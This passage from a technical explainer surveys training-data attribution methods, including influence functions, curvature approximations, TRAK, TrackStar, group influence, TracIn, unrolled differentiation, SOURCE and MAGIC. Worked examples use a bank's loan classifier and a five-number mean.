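Even so, G is as large as H. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, shrinks it by first assuming that there is no curvature between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. It then replaces each block with two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients with respect to the sums that the layer computes from them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. The inverses of the two small matrices combine directly into the inverse of the whole approximated block.

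The second stage is only exact if the inputs and gradients are statistically independent. Suppose a weight's input and its output-side gradient are both 1 for the same half of the records and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature for the weight is the average of the squared input times the squared gradient, which is 0.5. K-FAC averages the two squares separately and then multiplies them, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Halving the curvature doubles the estimated shift. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) takes the main directions of curvature from K-FAC but measures the curvature along each of them from the data. In this one-weight example it would recover 0.5. In a real layer, K-FAC's directions can also be wrong, and EK-FAC does not fix that.

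Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In their tests, it was about as accurate as LiSSA-style iteration and orders of magnitude faster. To handle models that large, they left out the attention layers, which move information between words, and searched only part of the training text.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each shortcut worsens attributions. They trained small networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, retraining about 5,000 times for each setting, and compared the linear datamodeling scores (LDS) of attributions based on five versions of the curvature. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton matrix generally scored highest, followed by the layer-by-layer version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows how much of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC came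 from each shortcut in an eight-layer network.

| Shortcut | After 10 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian | 72% | 5% |
| Ignoring curvature between layers | 13% | 47% |
| Factoring each layer (EK-FAC) | −2% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 39% |

The Gauss-Newton matrix was thus a poor substitute early in training and a good one later, when the network fitted its data closely. Influence estimates that rely on it may be less accurate for early checkpoints.

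It is less clear that the ranking holds for larger models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a controlled test on language models, found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction and used plain K-FAC. However, the test used compressed gradients, which may have changed the comparison. EK-FAC can also serve as a starting point for iteration. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that this took fewer steps than iterating without EK-FAC, and that the more accurate inverse significantly improved attribution.

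#### Random projection

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced together with the LDS, compresses the gradients instead of factoring the Hessian. It treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of its own output, which turns the problem into a logistic regression with as many inputs as the network has parameters. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix then reduces it to a much shorter list φ. Random mixing of this kind approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, and the formula needs little else. The score of training example i for a test example z is

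φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples, so that ΦᵀΦ is a small stand-in for the Hessian, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to example i's correct label. Park and colleagues average the parts of this formula over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and set small scores to zero.

The full formula for logistic regression also has a denominator that corrects for an example's own contribution to the curvature, the same correction that changes 6 to 5 in the five-number example. Park and colleagues found that the denominator made little difference and left it out. In their tests, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and took, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. TRAK outputs a score for each example's effect on a prediction, so an analyst can't use it to get the shift in the original parameters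 directly.

TRAK worked poorly on much larger collections of text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used it to find the sentences behind a language model's factual answers. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first. TRAK scored 0.401 when each fact had 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attributed this largely to how TRAK computes and corrects its gradients and to its failure to scale them to a common length.

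Their own method, TrackStar, also uses random projection but prepares the gradients differently:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each passage, and divide each entry by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training software already tracks.
2. Project the result down to 65,536 numbers.
3. Correct for directions in which many gradients are large, including directions that merely reflect the wording of the questions.
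4. Scale every gradient to length 1 and take dot products.

With these changes, Chang and colleagues could search all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. The last step keeps passages with unusually large gradients from appearing near the top of every list. It also removes information about how far the model would move, because the resulting score, between −1 and 1, measures only how well two gradients line up. An analyst can therefore use TrackStar to list suspicious documents, but cannot add up its scores to predict how much a gap between groups would shrink.

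The documents on such a list may also seem unrelated to the model's answer. A plain keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the relevant fact, but briefly training the model further on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than training it on the keyword search's passages. Many of TrackStar's passages supported the answer indirectly, for instance by giving the model more examples of a name or a type of relation.

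#### Leaving the Hessian out

The simplest option is to replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of two gradients, ∇F and ∇ℓₖ. In the example with curvatures of 2 and 0.02, the shifts of 0.5 and 50 both become 1. Yang and colleagues argue that the dot product reliably indicates whether an example helps or harms, though it may not recover the size of the influence. They trained a three-layer network on 200 points, 20 of them with wrong labels. The dot product separated the mislabelled points from the rest, but the influence-function scores did not, probably because the inverse Hessian was inaccurate.

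Koh and Liang had found a case in which the sign is wrong. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from sevens and scored the training images for a particular test image of a seven. Without the Hessian, every training image of a seven looked helpful and every image of a one looked harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so all the images point in broadly the same direction. Including the Hessian correctly revealed that many of the sevens were harmful. The two results are compatible, because comparing an example with a whole validation set is a good way to catch wrong labels, but explaining one decision, or one group's treatment, can depend on differences between correctly labelled records. Yang and colleagues also report that the dot product becomes unreliable when the model is undertrained.

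### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the Hessian there is invertible. The bank's classifier meets all three conditions if its loss includes a small penalty on large weights, a common addition that ensures that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Koh and Liang tested the formula on such a classifier with 7,840 parameters, and the formula's predictions closely matched the results of leave-one-out retraining.

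A neural network normally has many minima. Retraining it from fresh parameters may lead to a different one, but a formula based on slopes and curvature at θ describes only the neighbourhood of θ. Having many minima is also why the inverse doesn't exist for the tiny network, where equally good settings lie next to one another.

Engineers also tend to stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. Suppose the five-number model stops at θ = 9. Training it further without 30 would bring it to 5, a shift of −4. But training it further with 30 would have brought it to 10, so +1 of the shift comes from the extra training and −5 from removing 30. Step 2 of the derivation sets ∇L(θ) to zero, so it cannot separate these two effects.

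In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) later derived the formula by treating the outcome of training as random, without assuming a single minimum.

### The question that the damped formula answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

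- The warm-start gap arises because retraining begins from fresh parameters, whereas the formula describes changes near the existing ones.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the existing parameters.
- The non-convergence gap is the effect of extra training, the +1 in the example above.
- The linearisation error comes from following a curve in a straight line.
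- The solver error comes from computing H⁻¹ only approximately.

In all the neural networks they tested, the first three dominated. The last two are errors of calculation, but the first three are differences between two questions. Bae and colleagues wrote down the question that the damped Gauss-Newton formula does answer and called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it finds the θ that minimises

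(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is the squared difference between the new prediction and the old one. The second term rewards a higher loss on example k, and the third penalises distance from the old parameters, with λ as the damping. The PBRF therefore describes how the existing model would change if it had to fit one example less well while otherwise predicting much as before. For the five-number model that stopped at 9, with ε = 1/5 and no damping, the PBRF gives 3.75, a shift of −5.25, which is close to the −5 that removal causes in fully trained models.

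To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and deleted 20 random training examples one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from the original starting parameters | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
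| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The influence estimates predicted the effects of retraining very poorly but predicted the PBRF well. The first two columns probably make the formula look worse than it is, because noise in the retraining can hide the effect of deleting one example. Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network, but they tested only the 100 most influential examples and retrained from the existing parameters.

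*Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on this reinterpretation, describing the damped formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, so using it to estimate the effect of removing an example completely still introduces linearisation error.

If the bank wants to adjust the model it already has, the PBRF is close to what it needs to know. If it plans to delete records and train a new model, the damped formula can suggest which records to look at, but only retraining will show whether the approval gap closes. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions don't have to match retraining exactly to find influential or mislabelled examples, which is their most common use.

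Published accuracy figures need the same care. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates for language models against the PBRF, which confirms that they calculated the formula well. They did not examine how well the PBRF reflects what happens in training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a network. The PBRF also depends on the damping λ. Raising λ keeps the answer closer to the existing model, so two analysts who choose different values can get different influences for the same record even if neither makes a mistake.

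## Why the effects of single examples do not add up to the effect of a subset

The influence formula estimates the effect of removing one record, but the bank suspects a whole branch. Most analysts estimate the effect of removing the branch by adding up the estimates for its records, although the real effects do not add up this way. The estimates can be added because the formula multiplies every record's gradient by the same inverse Hessian, so the bank can score each record once and sum the scores for any branch.

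In the model of the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, removing 8 and 30 together moves the mean from 10 to 4, a shift of −6. The influence estimates for the two numbers, +0.4 and −4, add up to −3.6, which would put the new mean at 6.4. More accurate estimates for the single numbers would not solve the problem, because even the exact shifts from retraining without each one, +0.5 for 8 and −5 for 30, add up to only −4.5.

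### Fewer records, each with more weight

Suppose the removed set S contains k of the n numbers. The remaining n − k numbers add up to nθ minus the sum of the numbers in S. Dividing by n − k gives the new mean, and subtracting θ gives the shift:

parameter shift = (sum of (θ − z) over every z in S) / (n − k)

For 8 and 30, the sum is (10 − 8) + (10 − 30) = −18. All three answers have this numerator and differ only in their denominators.

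| Calculation | Divisor | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two influence estimates | 5 | −3.6 |
| Sum of the two exact single removals | 4 | −4.5 |
| Removing both numbers | 3 | −6 |

The influence formula divides by five, as if no number had been removed. The exact effect of removing one number is found by dividing by four. When both numbers are removed, each of the other three makes up a third of the mean instead of a fifth, so the same total deviation from the original mean shifts the mean further.

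The summed influence estimate is 1 − p times the true shift, where p is the share of the data removed. It is 10% too small for a branch with a tenth of the records and 50% too small for a subset with half of them. If this were the only error, the bank could correct the estimate by dividing it by 1 − p.

### Similar records can stand in for one another

Dividing by 1 − p works for the mean because every number contributes the same curvature to the loss. In a model with more parameters, a tiny group of examples can contribute much of the curvature in one direction.

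Suppose that 10 of the bank's 10,000 borrowers are farmers, of whom five repaid and five defaulted. A model with squared-error loss has a parameter w that only predicts the farmers' repayment rate, so training sets w to 0.5. Removing the five farmers who repaid moves w to 0, a shift of −0.5, but the summed influence estimate is −0.25. Dividing by 1 − p barely changes the estimate, because the five records are only 0.05% of the data. The estimate is half the true size because those records supplied half of the loss's curvature in w.

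Adding up the exact effects of single removals is also misleading. Removing one of the farmers who repaid lowers w only from 0.5 to about 0.44, because four others who repaid remain. Five such changes add up to about −0.28. The earlier example of the two prejudiced branches was more extreme, since removing either one alone left the approval gap unchanged. A source that records one group's defaults in a consistently prejudiced way will tend to contain many similar records, so sums may be least reliable for the subsets that matter most.

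### How well the sums track retraining

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested sums of single-example influence estimates on logistic regressions, using five datasets that covered hospital readmissions, spam, two kinds of images, and text about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they built 1,700 subsets with between 0.25% and 25% of the training records, then retrained the model without each subset. To make the test hard, they formed many subsets from records with similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test example.

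The rank correlation between the summed estimates and the actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The sums were usually too small, often by a lot, except for some groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. A bank with a model of this kind could therefore use the sums to decide which branch to investigate first, but not to predict how much a gap would shrink.

The sums also predicted the effects of removing naturally occurring groups fairly well. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each crowdworker wrote many examples. The summed influence of a worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of retraining without them, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence. Automatic rules labeled the chemical and disease data, and each rule gave only positive or only negative labels. Removing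 a rule that covered many records changed the balance between the two classes, which improved the model's performance on one class and worsened it on the other. Removing a branch that recorded mostly defaults could have a similar effect.

Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to the change in curvature. The Newton step, which recalculates the Hessian for the remaining data, gave results close to retraining on most of their datasets. They also showed that for k identical records, each supplying a share h of the curvature in its own direction, the Newton step equals the summed estimate divided by 1 − kh. The five farmers each supply a tenth, so the corrected estimate is −0.25/(1 − 0.5) = −0.5, which is exact.

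This factor can also make the ranking wrong. A branch whose sum needs doubling may look less influential than one whose sum needs hardly any correction. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the sum and the Newton step had opposite signs, so the high correlations are not guaranteed to hold beyond the datasets and models they tested.

### Correcting the parameter shift

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, proposed a correction that, unlike the Newton step, reuses the original inverse Hessian. Let Δ₁ be the summed influence estimate divided by 1 − p, and H_S the average Hessian of the records in the subset. For removal, their second-order estimate is

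parameter shift ≈ Δ₁ + p/(1 − p) × (H⁻¹H_S − I) Δ₁

The extra term depends on the difference between the subset's curvature and that of the whole dataset. For 8 and 30 the two curvatures are equal, so the term is zero and Δ₁ = −3.6/0.6 = −6 is exact. If the subset's records have more than average curvature in the direction of the shift, removing them lowers the average curvature in that direction, and the term makes the shift larger. For the farmers, it moves the estimate from −0.25 to −0.375, halfway to the true −0.5. The remaining difference would come from third-order and higher terms, which the formula leaves out.

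In a test with logistic regression on handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues removed half of the training data. The correlation with the results of retraining was more than 55% higher for the second-order estimates than for the plain sums. For deep networks, neither method gave good estimates.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* divides each record's influence by 1 − h, where h is again the share of the curvature that the record supplies, and then adds up the results. The bank would still have one score per record and could sum the scores for any branch. In the five-number model h is 1/5, so the correction turns −3.6 into −4.5, which is the sum of the exact effects of removing each number on its own.

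The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data, because a single record can then supply much of the curvature in some direction. The paper tested it on logistic regressions for images, sound and text, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled estimates were more accurate than the plain ones on every dataset, and usually close to the results of retraining. On pictures of cats and dogs, with 2,048 features and 9,600 training images, the plain sums ranked the subsets incorrectly because different ways of choosing a subset produced errors of different sizes. If most records need a similar correction, the plain sums are too small by a similar factor but still rank the subsets correctly, which helps to explain the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found.

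Rescaling hardly changes the scores for the bank's classifier, because with four parameters and 10,000 records the average h is only 0.0004. The estimate for a typical branch with a tenth of the data therefore remains about 10% too small. Rescaling also doesn't correct for records that stand in for one another, and for the farmers it gives −0.28. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that different records affect the model in nearly perpendicular directions, which is the opposite of the farmers' case. For random data in linear regression, the analysis suggests keeping the number of removed records well below n/√d, where d is the number of parameters. That limit is about 212 for a dataset the size of the cat and dog pictures. In practice the method also did well on many clusters of similar records, although all the tests used logistic regression.

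### Interactions in the measured quantity

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the plain summed shift, written δ, but add a term for the curvature of the measured quantity F:

change in F ≈ ∇Fᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_Fδ

Here H_F is the matrix of second derivatives of F. Because δ is a sum over records, the new term is a sum over pairs of records, including each record paired with itself. It grows when two records shift the model in similar directions and shrinks when they shift it in opposite directions.

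If F is the squared error on a new number, 20, then removing 8 and 30 raises F from 100 to 256. With δ = −3.6, the first term predicts a rise of 72 and the second adds 13. That 13 includes −3.2 from the pairing of 8 with 30, which is negative because removing each number shifts the prediction in the opposite direction from removing the other. The total of 85 is closer to the true rise of 156 but still far too low. With the correct shift of −6, the two terms give 120 + 36 = 156. The interaction term therefore corrects a different error from the one that Basu and colleagues addressed, and it cannot make up for a shift that is too small.

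Heo and colleagues showed that, in logistic regression, the interaction between two similar records depends on whether their labels agree. Two records with the same label are redundant, so adding both to the training data lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. When the labels differ, adding both lowers the loss by more than that sum, because together the records help locate the boundary between the classes.

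They tested the method against retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a convolutional network. Each test used 50 groups, most made up of 400 training examples with similar model outputs. The plain sums ranked the groups well in some settings, but their correlation with retraining was near zero in the harder ones. Koh and colleagues' reassuring results for logistic regression therefore do not extend to neural networks and groups of near-duplicates. Including the interaction term gave the highest rank correlation in all six settings, up to 0.67 above that of the plain sums. Adding Basu and colleagues' term either made little difference or made the estimates much worse.

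Ignoring interactions also leads to poor choices of data. Heo and colleagues picked 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to train Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, for each of seven tasks. Picking the examples with the best individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice and the 66.9 from a method that allowed for interactions. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the examples with the best individual scores came from only a few of the ten classes. Because examples interact, the 500 records with the largest individual scores are not necessarily the 500 whose joint removal would change a model most.

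### Opposing records within a group

A sum of individual scores close to zero can mean that a branch's records have little effect, or that they have large effects that cancel out. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of the scores to distinguish the two cases. Its measure of spread, Bregman information, is half the variance of the scores when the aim is to explain a single quantity F.

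They also use the differences within a group to improve the estimate. Suppose a branch's records include the five farmers who repaid along with many ordinary borrowers. The farmers' part of the estimated shift needs doubling, while the rest needs little correction, so multiplying the whole estimate by one number cannot fix both. The method corrects the parts separately:

1. Divide the group's records into clusters with similar gradients.
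2. Calculate the estimated parameter shift for each cluster. These shifts still add up to the plain estimate.
3. Choose a weight for each cluster's shift, taking into account the curvature that disappears along with the removed records.

Choi and colleagues tested this on 100 random groups for each of three models. The table gives R², which is 1 if the predicted changes in test loss match the reference exactly. The last column shows the result of applying the same curvature correction in every direction, without limiting it to the clusters' shifts.

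| Model and share removed | Plain sum | One weight | Two clusters | Every direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dog and fish photographs, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Small network, handwritten digits, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | not reported |

The plain sums already ranked the groups almost perfectly, with median correlations of at least 0.98, so the method mainly improves the predicted size of the effects. The predictions were compared with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the existing model would adjust, so the figures do not show how well the method predicts the results of retraining. The groups were also random, unlike the records of a single branch.

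A small cluster can matter a lot. In one group of 6,000 digits, the method put 5,997 images in one cluster and three in the other. Across all 100 groups of digits, using only the larger cluster's contribution cut the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636.

The spread of scores is a useful warning sign only for small groups. When Choi and colleagues removed 1% of the data, the median correlation between the spread and the squared error of the plain sum was between 0.53 and 0.87, depending on the model. When they removed half of the data, it was at most 0.15.

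### Scoring whole groups at once

If the bank only wants to compare branches, it doesn't need a score for every record. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into groups in advance and scores each group directly. The gradient of a group's total loss equals the sum of its members' gradients, and computing it for a whole batch takes about as long as for one record. With 20 branches of 500 records each, the bank would need 20 batched gradients instead of 10,000 separate ones. The saving is smaller if a group is too large for one batch.

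The GGDA method was up to 10 to 50 times faster than scoring individual examples. It does not account for non-additivity, because a group's score is exactly the sum of its members' influence estimates when both use the same Hessian.

Scoring groups also loses detail, since every record in a group gets the same rank. Ley and colleagues measured this loss by giving some training examples wrong labels and checking groups in order of their scores. In the table, 0.5 means that checking in this order found wrong labels no faster than chance, and the figures in brackets are running times in seconds. The first three rows use the LiSSA algorithm for the inverse Hessian. The last row uses the empirical Fisher matrix, which is built from the gradients and substitutes for the Hessian.

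| Data | Single examples | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, credit records | 0.650 (18.5) | 0.627 (10.2) | 0.621 (9.8) | 0.620 (9.7) |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.640 (220) | 0.647 (35) | 0.639 (26) | 0.534 (23) |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 0.656 (835) | 0.661 (468) | 0.678 (452) | 0.685 (447) |
| QNLI, questions and sentences | 0.667 (2,207) | 0.684 (187) | 0.605 (145) | 0.508 (135) |

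Groups of 16 reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it. Groups of 256 were nearly useless for finding wrong labels in two of the four datasets, and smaller groups already gave most of the time saving.

An individual influence score estimates the effect of removing one record while all the others stay, so it is a poor guide to removing thousands together. To discard unimportant data, Ley and colleagues removed the three quarters of the HELOC records that a logistic regression's influence scores ranked lowest. Accuracy was 47.9% when they removed records by individual score and 71.6% when they removed them in groups of 256.

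The results depended on the grouping method. Clustering examples by their gradients worked best because the examples in each group then affected the model in similar ways. Among random groups of 64, the most important groups contained roughly equal numbers of examples with positive and negative scores. A bank that groups its records by branch cannot choose groups whose records affect the model similarly. If half of a branch's records widen the approval gap and the other half narrow it, the branch's score may be close to zero. The bank would then have to score parts of the branch separately to find the records that widen the gap.

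## How a subset's influence changes during training

Influence functions use gradients and curvature from the finished model, so they cannot show when a record had its effect. This hardly matters for the bank's classifier, which reaches nearly the same parameters whatever path training takes, but a record can shape a neural network early in training and look unimportant later. For the borrower who repaid, the slope for the income weight is −0.75 when an untrained classifier gives her a 0.5 chance of repaying, but only −0.015 once the model gives her a 0.99 chance. Her record pushed the weight fifty times harder at the start than at the end, but an estimate made at the end uses only the second figure.

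The problem is worse when training has several stages. A language model may learn first from web pages and then from a smaller, curated collection. The influence formula assumes that the model is at a minimum of a single loss over all the data. The second stage no longer minimises the loss on the web pages, so the formula does not describe their influence on the final model.

### Adding up effects along the run

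One remedy is to follow the loss on a test example during training and credit each fall to the training example used in that step. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this idea into a method called TracIn. If every step used a single example, the credits would add up exactly to the total fall in the loss. Real steps use batches, and an analyst usually picks the test example only after training. TracIn therefore estimates each credit from gradients, and its practical version uses saved checkpoints in place of the full run:

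TracIn score of example i for test example z = the sum over checkpoints of η × ∇ℓᵢ(θ) · ∇ℓ_z(θ)

Here θ is the checkpoint's parameters and η is the learning rate at that point. Calculating the score doesn't require a Hessian. The score is positive if a step that lowers the loss on i also lowers the loss on z.

To test the method, Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, giving each the wrong label to which a network trained on the correct labels assigned the highest probability. They then ranked the images by their influence on their own loss, which tends to be high for mislabelled outliers. The top 20% of this ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top 20% of a ranking by influence functions contained less than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer.

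The scores varied between checkpoints. The highest-scoring images included more mislabelled deer and frogs at the epoch 30 checkpoint and more trucks at the epoch 150 checkpoint, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. On handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched those from the whole run better than scores from the last checkpoint did. By the end of training, the loss has flattened and the gradients are small.

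TracIn also handles duplicates differently from leave-one-out retraining. Removing either of the two prejudiced branches alone changes nothing, but TracIn assigns influence to both because both pushed the model in the same direction. This helps find possible sources of bias, but it also means that the score does not predict the effect of deleting data.

The five numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 illustrate the difference. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses all five numbers in every step. Halving the loss to ½(θ − z)² makes the gradient θ − z and the curvature 1. The parameter moves from 0 to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375, and approaches 10. For a new number, 20, the first step gives 30 a credit of (0.5/5) × (0 − 20) × (0 − 30) = 60. The next three credits are 37.5, 28.1 and 23.9. Near θ = 10, each further step adds about 20 to the total credit for 30, although θ has almost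 stopped changing. The gradients of the other four numbers nearly cancel the gradient of 30, and those four numbers together receive about −20 per step. The total credit for 30 therefore keeps growing as training continues, while the effect of removing 30 settles at a fixed value.

### Following a removal step by step

Unrolled differentiation accounts for how later training steps counteract the effect of reducing one record's weight. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and keeps a running estimate, Δ, of the resulting parameter shift, which at the end of the run gives the change in the final parameters.

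1. Before the first step both runs have the same parameters, so Δ = 0.
2. In each step, removing the record takes away its push. This changes the parameters by (η/n) × g, where g is the record's gradient at the current θ.
3. From the second step on, the two runs are already Δ apart, so the gradients of all the records differ as well, by about HΔ. The step therefore shrinks the old shift to (1 − ηH)Δ.
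4. Adding the two parts gives the new shift, and the calculation moves on to the next step.

new Δ = (1 − ηH) × old Δ + (η/n) × g

With several parameters, Δ and g are vectors, H is the Hessian at that step, and 1 becomes the identity matrix. For the five numbers, ηH is 0.5, so each step keeps half the old shift. The table tracks the shift caused by removing 30. Its last column shows the true difference from a run in which 30 has zero weight but the sum is still divided by five.

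| Step | θ with all five numbers | Kept from the old shift | New push | Estimated shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −4 | −4.3 |
| 3 | 8.75 | −2 | −2.25 | −4.25 | −4.83 |
| 4 | 9.375 | −2.125 | −2.125 | −4.25 | −5.02 |

After that, the estimate settles towards −4, the value the influence function gave, while the true shift settles towards −5. Unrolling therefore gives the same estimate as the influence function for a model trained to its minimum. If training stops after one step, the unrolled estimate of −3 is exact, and the influence function's −4 would be wrong.

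Unrolling also divides the shift among the steps. The −4.25 after step 4 consists of −0.375 from the first step, −0.625 from the second, −1.125 from the third and −2.125 from the fourth. The first push was the largest, at −3, but each of the next three steps halved it. If the model had seen 30 only in the first step, its effect would soon have faded. In a network, the effects of early data last longest in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because 1 − ηH is close to 1 there and later steps undo little of the change.

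Exact unrolling needs the parameters and a product with the Hessian at every step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest model on which researchers had used it by then had 300,000 parameters. For larger models, some researchers had unrolled only the last epoch, which leaves out the effects of earlier training. The HyDRA method sets the Hessian to zero, so the shifts from earlier steps never shrink. In the example with five numbers, the estimate after step 4 would be −9.9 instead of −4.25, and it would keep growing in magnitude.

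### Dividing the run into segments

Bae, Lin and colleagues proposed a cheaper version called SOURCE. It cuts the run into a few segments, such as early, middle and late training, and treats the average gradient, Hessian and learning rate as constant within each one. The recursion then has a closed form. Over a segment of K steps, in a direction with curvature σ:

share of an earlier shift that survives = exp(−ηKσ)

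new shift from the segment = (1/n) × (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ × the record's average gradient

With a learning rate η of 0.01 and K = 100 steps, ηK is 1. A shift in a direction with curvature 5 then shrinks to 0.7% of its size by the end of the segment, while one in a direction with curvature 0.01 keeps 99%. SOURCE calculates the final effect of a record from the first segment by multiplying its shift by the fraction that remains after each later segment.

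In the second formula, the factor (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ behaves much like 1/(σ + λ), where the damping λ is 1/(ηK). A damped influence function is therefore close to SOURCE with a single segment, except that its gradients and Hessian come from the end of the run. On this view, the length of training and the learning rate determine the damping, so the analyst no longer has to guess it.

Treating the first four steps of the five-number run as a single segment gives −4.27, compared with −4.25 from exact unrolling. The two values are close partly by luck, because using one average gradient makes the estimate too large and replacing repeated multiplication with an exponential makes it too small.

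SOURCE estimates the averages from a handful of checkpoints and uses EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian. It takes as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints, although a variant that averages the parameters within each segment needs only one calculation per segment. Because SOURCE estimates a record's average effect across a segment, it can be used without knowing which batch contained the record.

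Bae, Lin and colleagues compared SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They retrained the models on 100 random halves of the data, at least five times per half, and calculated each method's linear datamodeling score. SOURCE scored highest on every task when each method could use only one trained model. When attribution scores were averaged over ten models, it scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10.

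SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the influence formula's assumptions fail. In one group of tests, the networks trained for only three epochs on data with corrupted targets or labels. In another, they trained on one dataset and then a second, to test how the first affected the final model. In these settings, SOURCE with one model usually did better than the other methods with ten. The two-stage tests are relevant to the bank if it first trains a model on national data and then adapts it to its own customers.

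### Calculating the derivative exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, dropped the approximations and computed the derivative through the whole training run. MAGIC starts from the finished model and calculates how the measured quantity F responds to the final parameters. It then goes back one step and calculates how F responds to the parameters before that step and to the weight of each record in that step's batch. Repeating this back to the first step and adding up each record's contributions gives the influence of every record at once. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the method uses an algorithm called REPLAY, whose memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

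When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they trained further on example instructions and answers, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size, whereas those from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

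MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of training data removed grew towards 20%. The method computes the derivative exactly but extends it in a straight line to make a prediction. In the five-number run, for example, the exact derivative after step 4 gives a shift of −4.25, while the true shift is −5.02. Removing a branch with a tenth of the bank's records would go well beyond the 1% at which MAGIC was nearly perfect, and the branch's records resemble one another more than those in a random sample do.

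MAGIC takes three to five times as long to explain the loss on one test example as it takes to train the model, which on CIFAR-10 meant 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for one example, but they can reuse most of their work for the next. MAGIC has to start again each time, so it is slow for explaining thousands of separate predictions. Tracing bias takes much less computation because the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities is one number, and a single backward calculation would estimate how much each of the bank's 10,000 records influenced it. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC only on losses for individual examples.

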